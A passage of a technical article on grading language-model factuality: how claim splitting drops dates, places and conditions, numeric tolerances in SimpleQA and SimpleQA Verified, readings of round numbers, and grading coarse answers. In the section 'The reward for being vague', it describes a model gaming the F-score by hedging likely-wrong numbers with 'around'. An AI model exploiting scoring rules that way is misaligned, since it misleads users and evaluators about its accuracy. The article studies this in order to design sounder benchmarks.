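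TriQua's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, VeriScore's at 0.88 to 0.89 and RefChecker's at 0.86 to 0.90. The mean absolute error, the average gap between the automatic and human scores for a biography, was about 8 percentage points for TriQua, 9 for VeriScore and 8.5 to 10 for RefChecker.

The team then removed the partial credit, so that a base triple and its qualifiers passed or failed together. TriQua's error rose with all five models and ended up higher than VeriScore's. With the largest Qwen model, for example, it rose from 8.2 to 9.2 points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua's advantage over VeriScore in this test therefore depends on partial credit. But the test can't show that partial credit is right, because the human scores also give it by counting small facts separately, which favors a system that does the same.

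Losing conditions also does less harm in biographies, because many of their facts are events that stay true without a date. RefChecker did worse on ClearFacts, a collection of 1,590 short claims with their own evidence. It scored lowest of the three with every model, 2 to 6 points behind TriQua on F1, an accuracy measure that penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims.

Grading the ClearFacts claims whole beat TriQua by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Liu and colleagues looked at 50 claims that the dataset and the whole-claim grader accepted but TriQua rejected. TriQua was too strict on 20 and split 4 incorrectly. But in 23 the claim was flawed, for example because it overclaimed or had the wrong scope, and the whole-claim grader missed the flaw. Some of the apparent advantage of not splitting therefore comes from missing errors in a claim's conditions.

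### What the other methods put back

Several methods from 2024 and 2025 were designed to restore the context missing from FActScore's claims, each focusing on a different kind. The table draws mainly on Liu and colleagues' survey of these methods, but its description of Core follows *MedScore* (2025), a study of medical answers that used Core as a filter.

| Method | What it restores or keeps | What can still go missing |
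|---|---|---|
| SAFE (2024) | Names in place of pronouns and of vague references such as "the study" | Dates, places and conditions lost in splitting |
| VeriScore (2024) | Dates and places | Statements it treats as uncheckable, with any context they supplied |
| Molecular Facts (2024) | A detail that tells namesakes apart | Conditions that don't concern the subject's identity |
| Core (2024) | Nothing: it selects the key claims from a finished list | Any condition that the splitter had already dropped |
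| DnDScore (2025) | The identity of people and things, with as little added text as possible | Conditions that don't concern identity |
| Claimify (2025) | Context that a claim needs to stand alone | A condition that ends up in a different claim |

The Claimify paper also gives three tests for any splitter: whether each claim follows from the text, whether it can stand alone, and whether the claims together cover the text. The coverage test is a weak safeguard for conditions. RefChecker's triples together cover the whole France sentence, but one of them still states the population without its condition.

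None of the six has a dedicated step for the unstated assumptions behind textbook physics. TriQua's instructions list "Water boils at 100 degrees" as an example of a checkable fact, without mentioning air pressure.

### Too little context and too much

Adding context to a claim can make it harder to verify. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes two criteria for how much to add. Decontextuality requires that the claim mean the same on its own as it did in the answer, and minimality requires that it include no more extra information than is needed for that. In the paper's example, an answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, a page about a different Ann Jansson may seem to support it. If it adds her birth date and club, the grader has to verify those too, and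 many pages about the right person won't mention them.

Among the rewrites *M* that keep the original meaning, they prefer the one that the most documents can support:

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in M} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support the rewrite *m*. The restriction to *M* is essential. More pages would support "France has a population of 64.5 million" than would support the same sentence with the overseas departments excluded, but dropping the exclusion changes the claim.

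To measure the harm from adding too much context, Gunjal and Durrett took the claims in 812 entries from a set of fact-checked ChatGPT answers and rewrote them with two prompts, SAFE's and a simpler one. They then generated articles that supported a claim's original content but not the detail the rewriting had added. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album, so an article that didn't call the album a compilation no longer supported the claim. After a manual check, they concluded that 1.7% of the claims rewritten with SAFE's prompt contained unnecessary additions of this kind, compared with 9.6% for the simpler prompt.

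Researchers measured the harm from too little context using 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on a page about the right person.

| Claims | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claims, as in FActScore | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's rewriting prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% |
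| Molecular Facts | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% |

Bare claims did worst, especially those that should have failed, because a page about a namesake could appear to support them. The simple prompt did best overall but added the most unnecessary detail. Gunjal and Durrett inspected 25 claims by hand and judged 52% of the Molecular Facts versions to be both clear and minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simple one. That sample is small, and all of these tests concern names. It is still unclear whether the same balance holds for years, territories or physical conditions.

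### Conditions the author never meant

A rewriter meant to restore a claim's missing context may add context that was not in the conversation. Gunjal and Durrett's rewriter changed "All taxes must be paid by April 15" to "In the US, all taxes must be paid by April 15". They count this addition as necessary, and it is if the conversation was about American taxes. But if someone in Britain had asked when their tax was due, the chatbot's answer would be wrong, and a grader could well accept the rewritten claim.

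This kind of mistake lowers the hallucination rate, so a developer is unlikely to look for it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a similar problem with a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter changes a false statement about his birth into a true one, the model that wrote the biography gets credit for a fact the splitter supplied.

Language models know a great deal, so it is hard to keep them from adding details that the source text lacks. In the Molecular Facts procedure, a model first uses its own knowledge to decide whether a name is ambiguous and whether a profession, birth year or location would settle it. It then rewrites the claim with that answer as context. Liu and colleagues found by inspection that VeriScore also sometimes adds information with no basis in the source text. Their instructions for TriQua forbid adding anything that the input doesn't state explicitly,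 and their test for standalone claims doesn't penalize a vague reference if the source was just as vague. That seems the right policy for scope, because the grader should know if the chatbot never indicated which country it meant.

### How much the splitter moves the score

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) used seven set-ups to split biographies of 500 people, written by 12 language models, into claims. The texts and the grader stayed the same, but the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, a claim-level hallucination rate between 65% and 76%.

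Most of that range comes from one set-up, which split sentences with a grammatical parser and produced claims such as "Rights are civil". The six set-ups that prompted a language model to do the splitting stayed between 33.0% and 35.3%. Two of them tied at 33.0%, although one produced 20.2 claims per biography and the other 43.5.

The shifts were larger for individual models than for the averages, however. GPT-4 led Alpaca 65B by 12.0 points under the set-up with the fewest claims and by 7.1 under the one with the most. With the parser, GPT-4 fell behind both Alpaca 65B and ChatGPT. These models are from 2023, but the comparison shows that the choice of splitter can change a ranking as well as a score.

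Changing the instruction in the prompt made little difference in these tests. The worked examples seemed to matter more, so a designer who wants claims to keep their conditions should probably include examples that do this.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether splitting a text into claims helps a grader reach the right verdict. They compared unsplit text with the output of three splitters, on datasets ranging from single Wikipedia claims to whole chatbot responses. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. On the Wikipedia claims, FActScore's splitter raised a weak grader from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one from 80.0% to 71.1%. On ChatGPT responses graded by GPT-4o-mini, the same splitter lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%, while VeriScore's raised it to 67.3%.

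They explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be the grader's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. Splitting reduces the complexity from $k_o$ to $k_d$, but it adds splitting mistakes and requires more searches, each of which can bring back poor evidence. If *e* is the error from a single search and *E* the combined error after splitting,

$$\text{gain} = A(k_d)(1 - E) - A(k_o)(1 - e)$$

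As an invented example, let *e* be 5% and *E* be 15%. A weak grader whose accuracy rises from 70% on whole texts to 85% on parts gains about 6 points. A strong grader that goes from 90% to 93% loses about 6 points. Hu and colleagues didn't measure *e* or *E* separately, so the formula explains the pattern but can't predict whether splitting will help in a new case.

They also sorted the splitting mistakes into four kinds: omitted context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. FActScore's method tended to split too far, while VeriScore's tended to leave context out. When they had a model look for these mistakes and revise the claims, accuracy with FActScore's splitter on the ChatGPT responses recovered from 57.9% to 67.0%.

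Later work supports the view that splitting doesn't always help. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that it barely changed GPT-4's performance and cost two to four times as much. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found gains only when each claim came with its own matching evidence. For the France sentence, that would mean searching for the 2026 figure without the overseas departments rather than for "France population". However, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a grader accepts a claim with several parts because the evidence supports some of them. This error can also affect a long sentence that keeps a claim together with its conditions, so VeriScore gives a wrong year zero only if the grader checks the year.

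Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that whether it is better to split an answer into claims or grade it whole depends on what the label means. When an answer had to be complete to count as supported, grading it whole worked better for every grader tested. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand using a less strict standard, splitting worked slightly better for every grader.

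### Disagreement about what counts as one claim

Designers can't settle these questions by copying what people do, because people split the same text differently. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents, which contain many conditions about who qualifies for what. Two people independently split three of the documents, and seven language models split 800. Even after several revisions of the guidelines, agreement still varied widely between the people, between the models, and between the two groups. Annotators differed over how finely to divide "if" and "and" sentences and whether to repeat a condition in every claim that depends on it. The models often dropped conditions altogether.

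Agreement was better in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), where people and ChatGPT divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. For 48 of the other 66, ChatGPT produced more claims. Where the numbers matched, the claims were also worded very similarly. Agreement may have been worse on the German documents because eligibility rules contain far more conditions than typical chatbot answers.

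### A procedure for keeping conditions

The following steps combine the parts of these methods that the evidence supports best. The examples are invented.

1. Before splitting, mark every condition in the question and the answer. This includes dates, places, populations, definitions, "if" and "unless", quantifiers such as "most", hedges such as "about", and assumptions such as "ignoring air resistance". A condition in an opening sentence may govern a whole paragraph.
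2. Split only where the parts could be true or false independently. "Galileo was born in Pisa in 1564" can become two claims, but "Curie won the physics prize in 1911" can't.
3. Copy each condition into every claim that it limits. If a physics answer begins "Ignoring air resistance", the claim that all objects fall at the same rate needs those words even if it comes four sentences later.
4. Add context only from the question or the answer, and record which of the two it came from. If neither supplies the country or the year, leave the claim as it is and mark its scope as unstated. How to grade such a claim is a separate decision.
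5. Search for evidence with the conditions included, and show the grader the question and the full answer alongside the claim.
6. Pass or fail the claim as a whole, and record which part failed.

The result then needs checking in both directions. Let *T* be the checkable content of the answer, read together with the question, and let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the claims. A good split satisfies

$$T \models c_i \ \text{ for every } i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \{c_1, \dots, c_n\} \models T$$

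The requirement on the left rules out splits that turn a true sentence into a false claim. The bare claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" fails it because the claim can be false while the original sentence about France is true. The requirement on the right rules out splits that turn a false sentence into only true claims. The split of the Curie sentence fails it because both claims can be true while the original sentence is false.

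Wanner and colleagues recommend a filter based on the left-hand requirement that discards any claim the original sentence doesn't support. When a claim has lost a condition, it's better to restore the condition, since discarding the claim removes a statement that the chatbot did make. Huang's completeness score uses a trained model to estimate how well the claims meet the right-hand requirement. The model was trained on examples with whole claims missing, so it may not detect cases where two facts are kept but the connection between them is lost.

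An automatic checker also needs strict instructions about dates and places. Liu and colleagues used instructions to accept a claim that omits its date or place, as long as the core statement is unchanged. All three systems scored above 99% on the biographies under that rule, so the scores are little evidence that the claims kept their dates. To find lost conditions, the checker should interpret each claim as if it were read today without any context.

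A designer can estimate how much the conditions still lost in splitting affect the score by having a grader judge a random sample of claims twice, once as the splitter wrote them and once with every condition restored by hand. If restoring the conditions changes 8 of 200 claims from false to true and 2 from true to false, the splitter has raised the sample's hallucination rate by a net 3 percentage points.

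## Grading approximate and rounded answers

The claim "Everest is 8,800 m high" contains no condition that a splitter could drop, so it reaches the grader unchanged. The grader must still decide whether an error of 49 m matters. Benchmark designers settle this by setting a tolerance, the margin of error within which a grader accepts an answer. The best-documented tolerances are in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, and Google's later revision of it.

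### Correct to the last significant figure

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions. Each should have "a single, indisputable answer", according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). A language model compares the response with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader's instructions appear in full in the paper by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. For numbers, they require the response to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If *r* is the reference and *u* is the place value of its last significant digit, a response *x* passes when

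$$|x - r| \le \frac{u}{2}$$

The instructions illustrate this with a question about how many citations a paper has. The last significant digit of the reference answer, 120k, is in the ten-thousands place, so any response that rounds to 120k is correct. The grader should accept 115k and 124k but reject 113k and 100k.

The tolerance depends on how precisely someone happened to write the reference, so a more careful answer key lowers every model's score. A reference of 120k allows an error of about 4%. A reference of 8,282 for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 allows only 0.006%, so 8,283 and 8,300 are both wrong. A response of 8,850 m for Everest's height fails if the answer key gives 8,849 m, but passes if the key gives 8,800 m, which allows anything from 8,750 to 8,850 m.

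The rule is also ambiguous for whole numbers that end in zeros. A reference of 200 may have one, two or three significant figures, so the rule could accept anything from 150 to 250 or only 200. An example in the instructions, meant to show that a response needn't repeat the unit, contradicts the rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m.

### Ranges written into the answer key

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions and replaced the rule for grading numbers. To find where the old grader was unreliable, they had it grade each response ten times at a high randomness setting, then read the responses whose grades varied most. One was about the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon, who could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913, according to the reference answer. The model had answered three stars a minute, which is 180 an hour. Whether 180 matches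 200 depends on how many of the reference's digits are significant, which the grader could not determine.

They fixed this by writing the acceptable range into each reference answer. The answer for the number of volunteers changed from 8,282 to 8,282 with a range from 8,199 to 8,365, so the grader only has to check whether a response falls inside that range. They chose the range for each question using four classes.

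| Class | Answers it covers | Share of numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | 44% |
| About 1% either way | Measurements and counts, generally from 51 to 10,000 | 42% |
| About 5% either way | Larger aggregates, such as big populations and national budgets | 6% |
| Excluded | Codes, identifiers and faulty entries | 8% |

SimpleQA's headline score is the F-score, or F1. It is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model got right, and the share it got right among those it attempted. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* questions not attempted,

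$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. (Haas and colleagues later removed 73 of them to make the test harder.) Gemini attempts nearly every question, so the gain amounts to about 20 more correct answers. Only about 100 of the questions have a range, which suggests that roughly one in five of Gemini's answers to them had failed because of the old rule.

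A shift of 1.9 points is larger than the gap between GPT-5 (52.3) and o3 (51.9) on the final 1,000 questions, and more than half the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro (55.6) and GPT-5. The ranges apply to all models, so they probably change the scores more than the ranking. But comparing one model's score under the old rule with another's under the new one could be misleading.

Those scores date from 2025 and are also difficult to compare with later ones. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI now reports the plain percentage of correct answers, and since 27 August 2026 it has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. With the new instruction, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the scores it had measured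 without it. Current scores therefore show how much a model can recall when pressed to guess, but they are little help in estimating how often it would give a false figure without that instruction.

Taken literally, the classes make the margin jump from 100 either way for a reference of 10,000 to 500 for a reference of 10,001. The examples for the 5% class include very large vote counts, although election officials count votes one by one. If a candidate wins by 51,000 votes to 49,000, a 5% margin on the winner's total includes results in which that candidate lost.

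A percentage margin also makes no sense on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. A 1% margin on longitude would allow an error of about 36 km for Lilongwe, at 33.77°, and none for Greenwich, at 0°. For Lilongwe, Haas and colleagues use a range about 5 km wide instead of a percentage.

### Near misses that pass and roundings that fail

Some of the paper's examples show what kinds of answers can be marked correct when a grader accepts a range. The reference length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, with an acceptable range of 103 to 107 km. A model answered that the organizers had shortened the race to 103 km because of extreme heat. The old grader marked this answer incorrect, and the new one marks it correct.

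But 103 isn't a rounded version of 105. Someone who knew the race was 105 km long and wanted a round number would say 100 km, which falls outside the range. Unless a good source gives 103 km, the model got the distance slightly wrong and stated it as a precise figure.

Another question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the accepted range is about 5% either way, from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model replied that the exact number was 2,111,532. In a test of memory, giving this answer the same grade as an invented figure would be harsh, because the first five digits are right. But in a test of factuality, the old verdict of incorrect seems better, because the model called the number exact and it wasn't. The same range would also accept "exactly 2,017,346", which is wrong by more than 94,000 visitors.

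A margin can be justified because it covers more than one reasonable way of counting, which is a better reason than closeness. For example, P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India for 1 year and 161 days, and the answer key accepts 1 year and 160 to 162 days. Counting both the first and the last day gives 162 days, which is within that range.

### What a round number signals

Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, starts from a road sign near Zurich airport that announces a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find it ridiculously precise, though nobody would remark on a sign that said 100 metres. Krifka explains the difference by what the speaker could have said instead. If someone says "thirty-eight", the listener concludes that they mean exactly 38, because the shorter "forty" would have served as a rough figure. "Forty" has no shorter alternative nearby, so it doesn't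 prompt the same conclusion. Its rough reading covers everything from about 36 to 44, while its exact reading covers only 40, so the rough reading is more likely to be right if the listener had no particular expectation.

How approximate a number sounds depends on more than the length of the word. "Mary waited for forty-five minutes" sounds rougher than "Mary waited for forty minutes", although it is longer. Krifka thinks this is because people measure on several scales at once, some finer than others. Forty-five is on the quarter-hour scale, where it covers 38 to 52 minutes. Forty isn't on that scale, so the listener has to use the five-minute scale, where it covers only about 38 to 42.

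In *Scalar vs. Epistemic Vagueness*, Sauerland and Stateva give "5 meters" a range of 4.5 to 5.5 m, 4.75 to 5.25 m or 4.95 to 5.05 m, depending on the scale. On their account, "approximately" selects the coarsest scale in play and "exactly" selects the finest. "4 meters 90" covers only 4.85 to 4.95 m, because shorter expressions already cover the wider ranges.

A grader who followed this theory would set the tolerance partly by how precise the answer is. "103 km" would cover 102.5 to 103.5 km, so it would be wrong for the 105 km race. "100 km", read as rounded to the nearest ten, would cover 95 to 105 km and just pass. SimpleQA Verified instead accepts "103 km" and rejects "100 km".

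The situation can override these defaults. Krifka mentions a seller who asks a thousand euros for a car and won't take less from a buyer who says that round numbers are approximate. In an arithmetic class, "forty" is the wrong answer to 13 + 26. Hoek's *Loose Talk, Scale Presuppositions and QUD* combines Krifka's scales with the question under discussion. On this view, no single tolerance can suit every question about the same quantity.

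Recent experiments cast doubt on the idea that listeners hear round numbers as approximate. In *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, Katzir and Ariel (2026) first asked 420 Americans whether sentences such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" were reasonable descriptions of the facts. When the number was off by 3 or 7, participants accepted round numbers more often than sharp ones such as 32. When it was off by 14, the difference disappeared. Three further experiments tested what people took such sentences to mean and whether they would call them true, and participants overwhelmingly treated round numbers as exact, just as they did sharp ones.

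The wording of a grader's instructions may therefore matter a good deal. Graders asked "Is this a reasonable description?" will probably pass more rounded answers than graders asked "Is this true?" The results also weaken the case for a generous tolerance, since many users may read a rounded figure as exact. But Katzir and Ariel deliberately gave participants no reason for wanting the number, so their findings apply best to graders who see a claim without the question it answers.

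### Grading "around"

Both versions of SimpleQA's grading instructions treat "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted when the reference is 120k, on the grounds that they neither confirm nor contradict it. They grade a plain "100k" as incorrect. The reasoning fits "more than 50k", which is true but leaves the number open, but it fits "around 100k" less well because that gives the listener an informative estimate.

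Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, offer a way to calculate how much. On their analysis, "*x* is around *n*" means that *x* lies within some distance *y* of *n*, but the speaker leaves *y* open. The listener has to allow for every possible distance. Values close to *n* fall within nearly all of the resulting intervals and remote values only within the widest, so hearing "around *n*" makes the close values more probable:

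$$p_n(k) \;\propto\; p(k) \cdot \Pr(y \ge d)$$

Here $p(k)$ is how probable the listener thought the value *k* was beforehand, $p_n(k)$ is how probable it is after "around *n*", and *d* is the distance between *k* and *n*. The last factor is the probability that the interval is wide enough to include *k*. If the listener starts out with no preference among the whole numbers from 0 to 2*n*, or among distances from 0 to *n*, the result is

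$$p_n(k) = \frac{n + 1 - d}{(n+1)^2}$$

In the citation example, counting in thousands, *n* is 100 and the true value is 120. Before the answer, each of the 201 possible values has a probability of 0.50%. After "around 100k", the probability of 120k rises to 81/10,201, or 0.79%, so the answer moves the listener towards the truth, which a refusal to answer would not do. On these assumptions, the answer makes every value from 50k to 150k more probable. Actual listeners seem to have a much narrower range in mind, according to an earlier experiment that Égré and colleagues cite.

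They also show why an honest speaker may prefer "around" to a range. Suppose a guest thinks that 70 people came to a party, is 80% confident that the number was between 60 and 80, and is certain only that it was between 40 and 100. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but uninformative, and "between 60 and 80" may be false. By saying "around 70", the guest conveys which numbers are most likely without ruling out 85. A grader who treats every "around" as a non-answer discards this information. But "around" has no sharp boundary, so a grader who accepts it needs some other basis for deciding how far off an answer can be.

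### How language models read imprecise numbers

Most graders are now language models, and research gives reason to doubt that they interpret approximate and rounded numbers well. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) gave three models released in 2024 short scenes that other researchers had already tested on people. In one, a friend asks whether a kettle was expensive, and the buyer replies with a price, such as "It cost $50." The models then estimated the probability of various actual prices.

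People were slightly more inclined to read a number as exact when it was sharp, such as $51, whereas the models were much more inclined to do so when it was round. The models' interpretations, including those of obvious exaggerations, correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53. Their estimates of what such items normally cost correlated with people's at about 0.9, so poor price estimates don't explain the gap. Giving the models an example of reasoning about the speaker's aims raised the correlations for interpretations to between 0.56 and 0.60.

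A later study, *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026), found models better at judging when precision matters. It compared GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 371 people who had rated speakers in everyday dialogues. In one dialogue, the speaker says a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500", either to an insurance agent or to a friend who might buy one. People rated the precise speaker as more competent, especially when the situation called for precision, as the insurance claim did.

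All three models reproduced the direction of every significant effect in the human data, but they often exaggerated its size. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's effects differed from the human effects by 148% of the human effect size, compared with 54% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for GPT-4o-mini. Asking the models to consider what else the speaker could have said, and what the speaker knew and wanted, reduced these figures to 134%, 31% and 30%. If a grader behaves the same way, it will lower the score for "about" in an insurance claim, where precision is needed, but may lower it too much.

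Neither study had models grade facts, and both used models well behind today's best, so the errors may have shrunk since. They are still a reason to put the tolerance in the answer key instead of asking the grader to judge what is close enough. The grader then only has to check whether a number falls between two limits, without working out what the speaker meant.

### Coarse answers

Someone who doesn't know a person's exact date of birth may still know the year. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, propose grading such answers against a list of correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. They call the method GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". Let $A_1$ hold the most specific correct answers, $A_2$ the next most specific and so on, and let $i^*$ be the first level that the response matches. Then

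$$\text{accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any level matches} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{informativeness} = \begin{cases} e^{-\lambda (i^* - 1)} & \text{if any level matches} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant *λ* determines how quickly credit falls as answers get coarser. The paper's example is Mark Bils, who was born on 1 December 1958. If the three levels are the full date, the month with the year, and the year alone, then setting *λ* to 0.5 gives these scores:

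| Response | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1958 | 1 | 1 |
| December 1958 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1958 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 22 March 1958 | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | Left out of the average | 0 |

In 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a date and got answers that included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. The model had apparently learned the year but made up the day and month. They propose sampling several answers and having a model output what the answers have in common, in this case "1958".

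In a test on 12,452 questions with Google's PaLM 2 models, accepting coarse answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points under ordinary decoding, because the models rarely gave any. With the sampling method, the gain was nearly 20 points, and the smaller model's share of wrong answers fell from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Letting that model say "I don't know" reduced wrong answers by about as much, but it then declined to answer 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under the sampling method.

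GRANOLA counts a response as a match if its word overlap with the reference exceeds a threshold. "March 22, 1958" shares one word of three with the reference "1958", which gives an overlap score of 0.5. With a threshold below 0.5, a wrong date would therefore be accepted as a match for the right year. A grader has to check the whole response, including any extra detail, against each level.

### The reward for being vague

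GRANOLA accuracy scores "1958" the same as the full date, so a model judged on accuracy alone is not penalized for always giving the coarsest answer on the list. Coarse answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could answer "Russia" when asked where someone with a Russian-sounding name was born. They exclude answers that anyone could give without knowing whom the question is about, such as "Earth", but this would not exclude "Russia".

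Rewarding informativeness discourages vague answers, but it can encourage guessing. Suppose a model is 30% sure of a full date and 90% sure of the year. With *λ* at 0.5, its expected score is 0.30 for the date and 0.33 for the year, so it does slightly better to give the year. With *λ* at 1, the expected score for the year is only 0.12, and the model does best by giving a date that is probably wrong. The formula has no penalty for errors, but one that Wei and colleagues suggest for SimpleQA would work here too. It subtracts *p* points for each wrong answer. With *p* and *λ* both at 1, the expected score is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 for the date and about 0.02 for the year, so giving the year is better again.

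SimpleQA's treatment of "around" creates a different loophole. In the F-score, a wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as a question not attempted. A model with 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones has an F-score of 50%. If it puts "around" in front of ten of its wrong numbers and the grader counts them as not attempted, its F-score rises to 52.6% and its share of incorrect answers falls to 40%, even though its numbers are no more accurate.

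The model can't identify the wrong numbers with certainty, but it can still raise its F-score by hedging. If every hedged number counts as not attempted, hedging helps whenever the chance of being right is less than half the current F-score, which here means less than 25%. Epoch AI's plain accuracy removes this advantage because incorrect and missing answers both score zero, but it also removes any reward for caution.

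Trading detail for reliability can still be useful if the model does it openly. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, samples many answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. It starts with the most frequent answer and adds the nearest alternatives. For the date of Brexit, for example, it would start with "2020" and add "2019" before "2016". A language model then writes a vaguer claim that covers each larger set. The method uses questions with known answers to work out how large the set must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. Asked for the largest city in the United States, a model that would have said "Los Angeles" might instead say "a coastal city".

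That claim is true, since New York is on the coast, but it is not what the person wanted to know. Jiang and colleagues changed the grader's instructions so that it no longer penalized general answers. Under this grading, a model of 7 billion parameters using this method beat the far larger GPT-4o for factuality on SimpleQA. A factuality score that ignores detail can therefore rank a model with less knowledge above one with more. Anyone who publishes such a score should also publish a measure of specificity.

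### Setting a tolerance

A single range around the reference can't both distinguish roundings from mistakes and exclude roundings that are too coarse for the question. Two limits can. Let *r* be the reference and *x* the number in the answer. The answer passes if

$$|x - r| \le s + \frac{g}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |x - r| \le T$$

The limit on the left checks whether *x* is an honest rounding. *s* is how far good sources differ from the reference, including any rounding in the reference. The step *g* is the spacing of the scale the answer seems to use, usually the place value of its last non-zero digit. For "8,800 m" it is 100 m, and for "forty-five minutes" it is 15 minutes.

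The limit on the right is the largest error acceptable for the question. It also protects users who take a round number as exact, because they will be off by no more than *T*. The designer should fix *s* and *T* before any model answers, so nobody can adjust them to suit a result.

If the question specifies a precision, that sets the tolerance *T*. "Exact" means zero, and "to the nearest metre" means half a metre. If the question has a clear purpose, *T* is the largest error that would leave the asker's conclusion intact, and it may differ for overestimates and underestimates. If the purpose is unknown, as in most benchmarks, the margins that Haas and colleagues chose are reasonable defaults, but which one applies should depend on how people obtain the figure, not on how large it is. That suggests zero for identifiers and for anything officials count one by one, 1% for direct measurements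 and 5% for estimates. Dates, coordinates and temperatures need a margin in days, kilometres or degrees.

If an answer says "about" or "around", the grader should drop the left limit, because the speaker claims only to be close, but keep the right one. The table applies the three rules to examples from this section, with *s* set to zero and invented values for *T*.

| Reference | Answer | *T* | Original SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | Two limits |
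|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 km | 103 km | 5 km | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| 105 km | 100 km | 5 km | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| 8,282 volunteers | 8,300 | 83 | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| 8,282 volunteers | 8,333 | 83 | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| 2,111,578 visitors, "exact" | 2,111,532 | 0 | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |
| 120k citations | around 100k | 6k | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |

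"Everest is 8,800 m high" always passes the limit on the left, because its error of 49 m is less than half of 100 m. Whether it also passes the limit on the right depends on what the student asked.

When *s* is larger than *T*, good sources disagree by more than the question allows. The designer should reword the question or drop it, as Haas and colleagues did with 44 numeric questions whose sources differed by more than 5%. The question about Annie Jump Cannon may be another such case. If 200 stars an hour is itself a rounded figure, a grader can't tell from the answer key that 180 is wrong.

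## Grading claims that hold only for some times, places or populations

In California, a driver who has stopped at a red light may usually turn right. In New York City, a driver may do so only where a sign allows it. If a chatbot writes "You can turn right on red" without naming a place, a tolerance for small errors won't help the grader, because whether the claim is true depends on the place.

### Five kinds of unstated scope

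Each claim below leaves out one part of its scope and changes from true to false when that part changes.

| What is unstated | Claim | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The UK is a member of the European Union. | In 2019 | In 2021 |
| Place or jurisdiction | You can turn right on red. | In California | In New York City, unless a sign allows it |
| Population | Aspirin is a safe treatment for a fever. | For most adults | For children, who risk a rare brain and liver disease called Reye's syndrome |
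| Definition | A tomato is a fruit. | In botany | In the US tariff law that the Supreme Court interpreted in 1893 |
| Measuring convention | Mauna Kea is taller than Everest. | From base to summit, including the part under the sea | From sea level |

People who ask a question in the present tense nearly always mean now, so a grader can fill in the date of the conversation. There is no such default for place. When a claim leaves out a definition or measuring convention, people may agree on every physical fact and still disagree about the claim, so more evidence won't help until somebody chooses a definition or convention.

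### Three policies

Let $S$ be the set of scopes that someone could reasonably have in mind, and let $c(s)$ mean that the claim is true for scope $s$. A designer can choose among three rules for passing a claim:

$$\text{question's scope: } c(s_q) \qquad \text{any reasonable scope: } c(s) \text{ for some } s \in S \qquad \text{stated scope: the answer names } s \text{ and } c(s)$$
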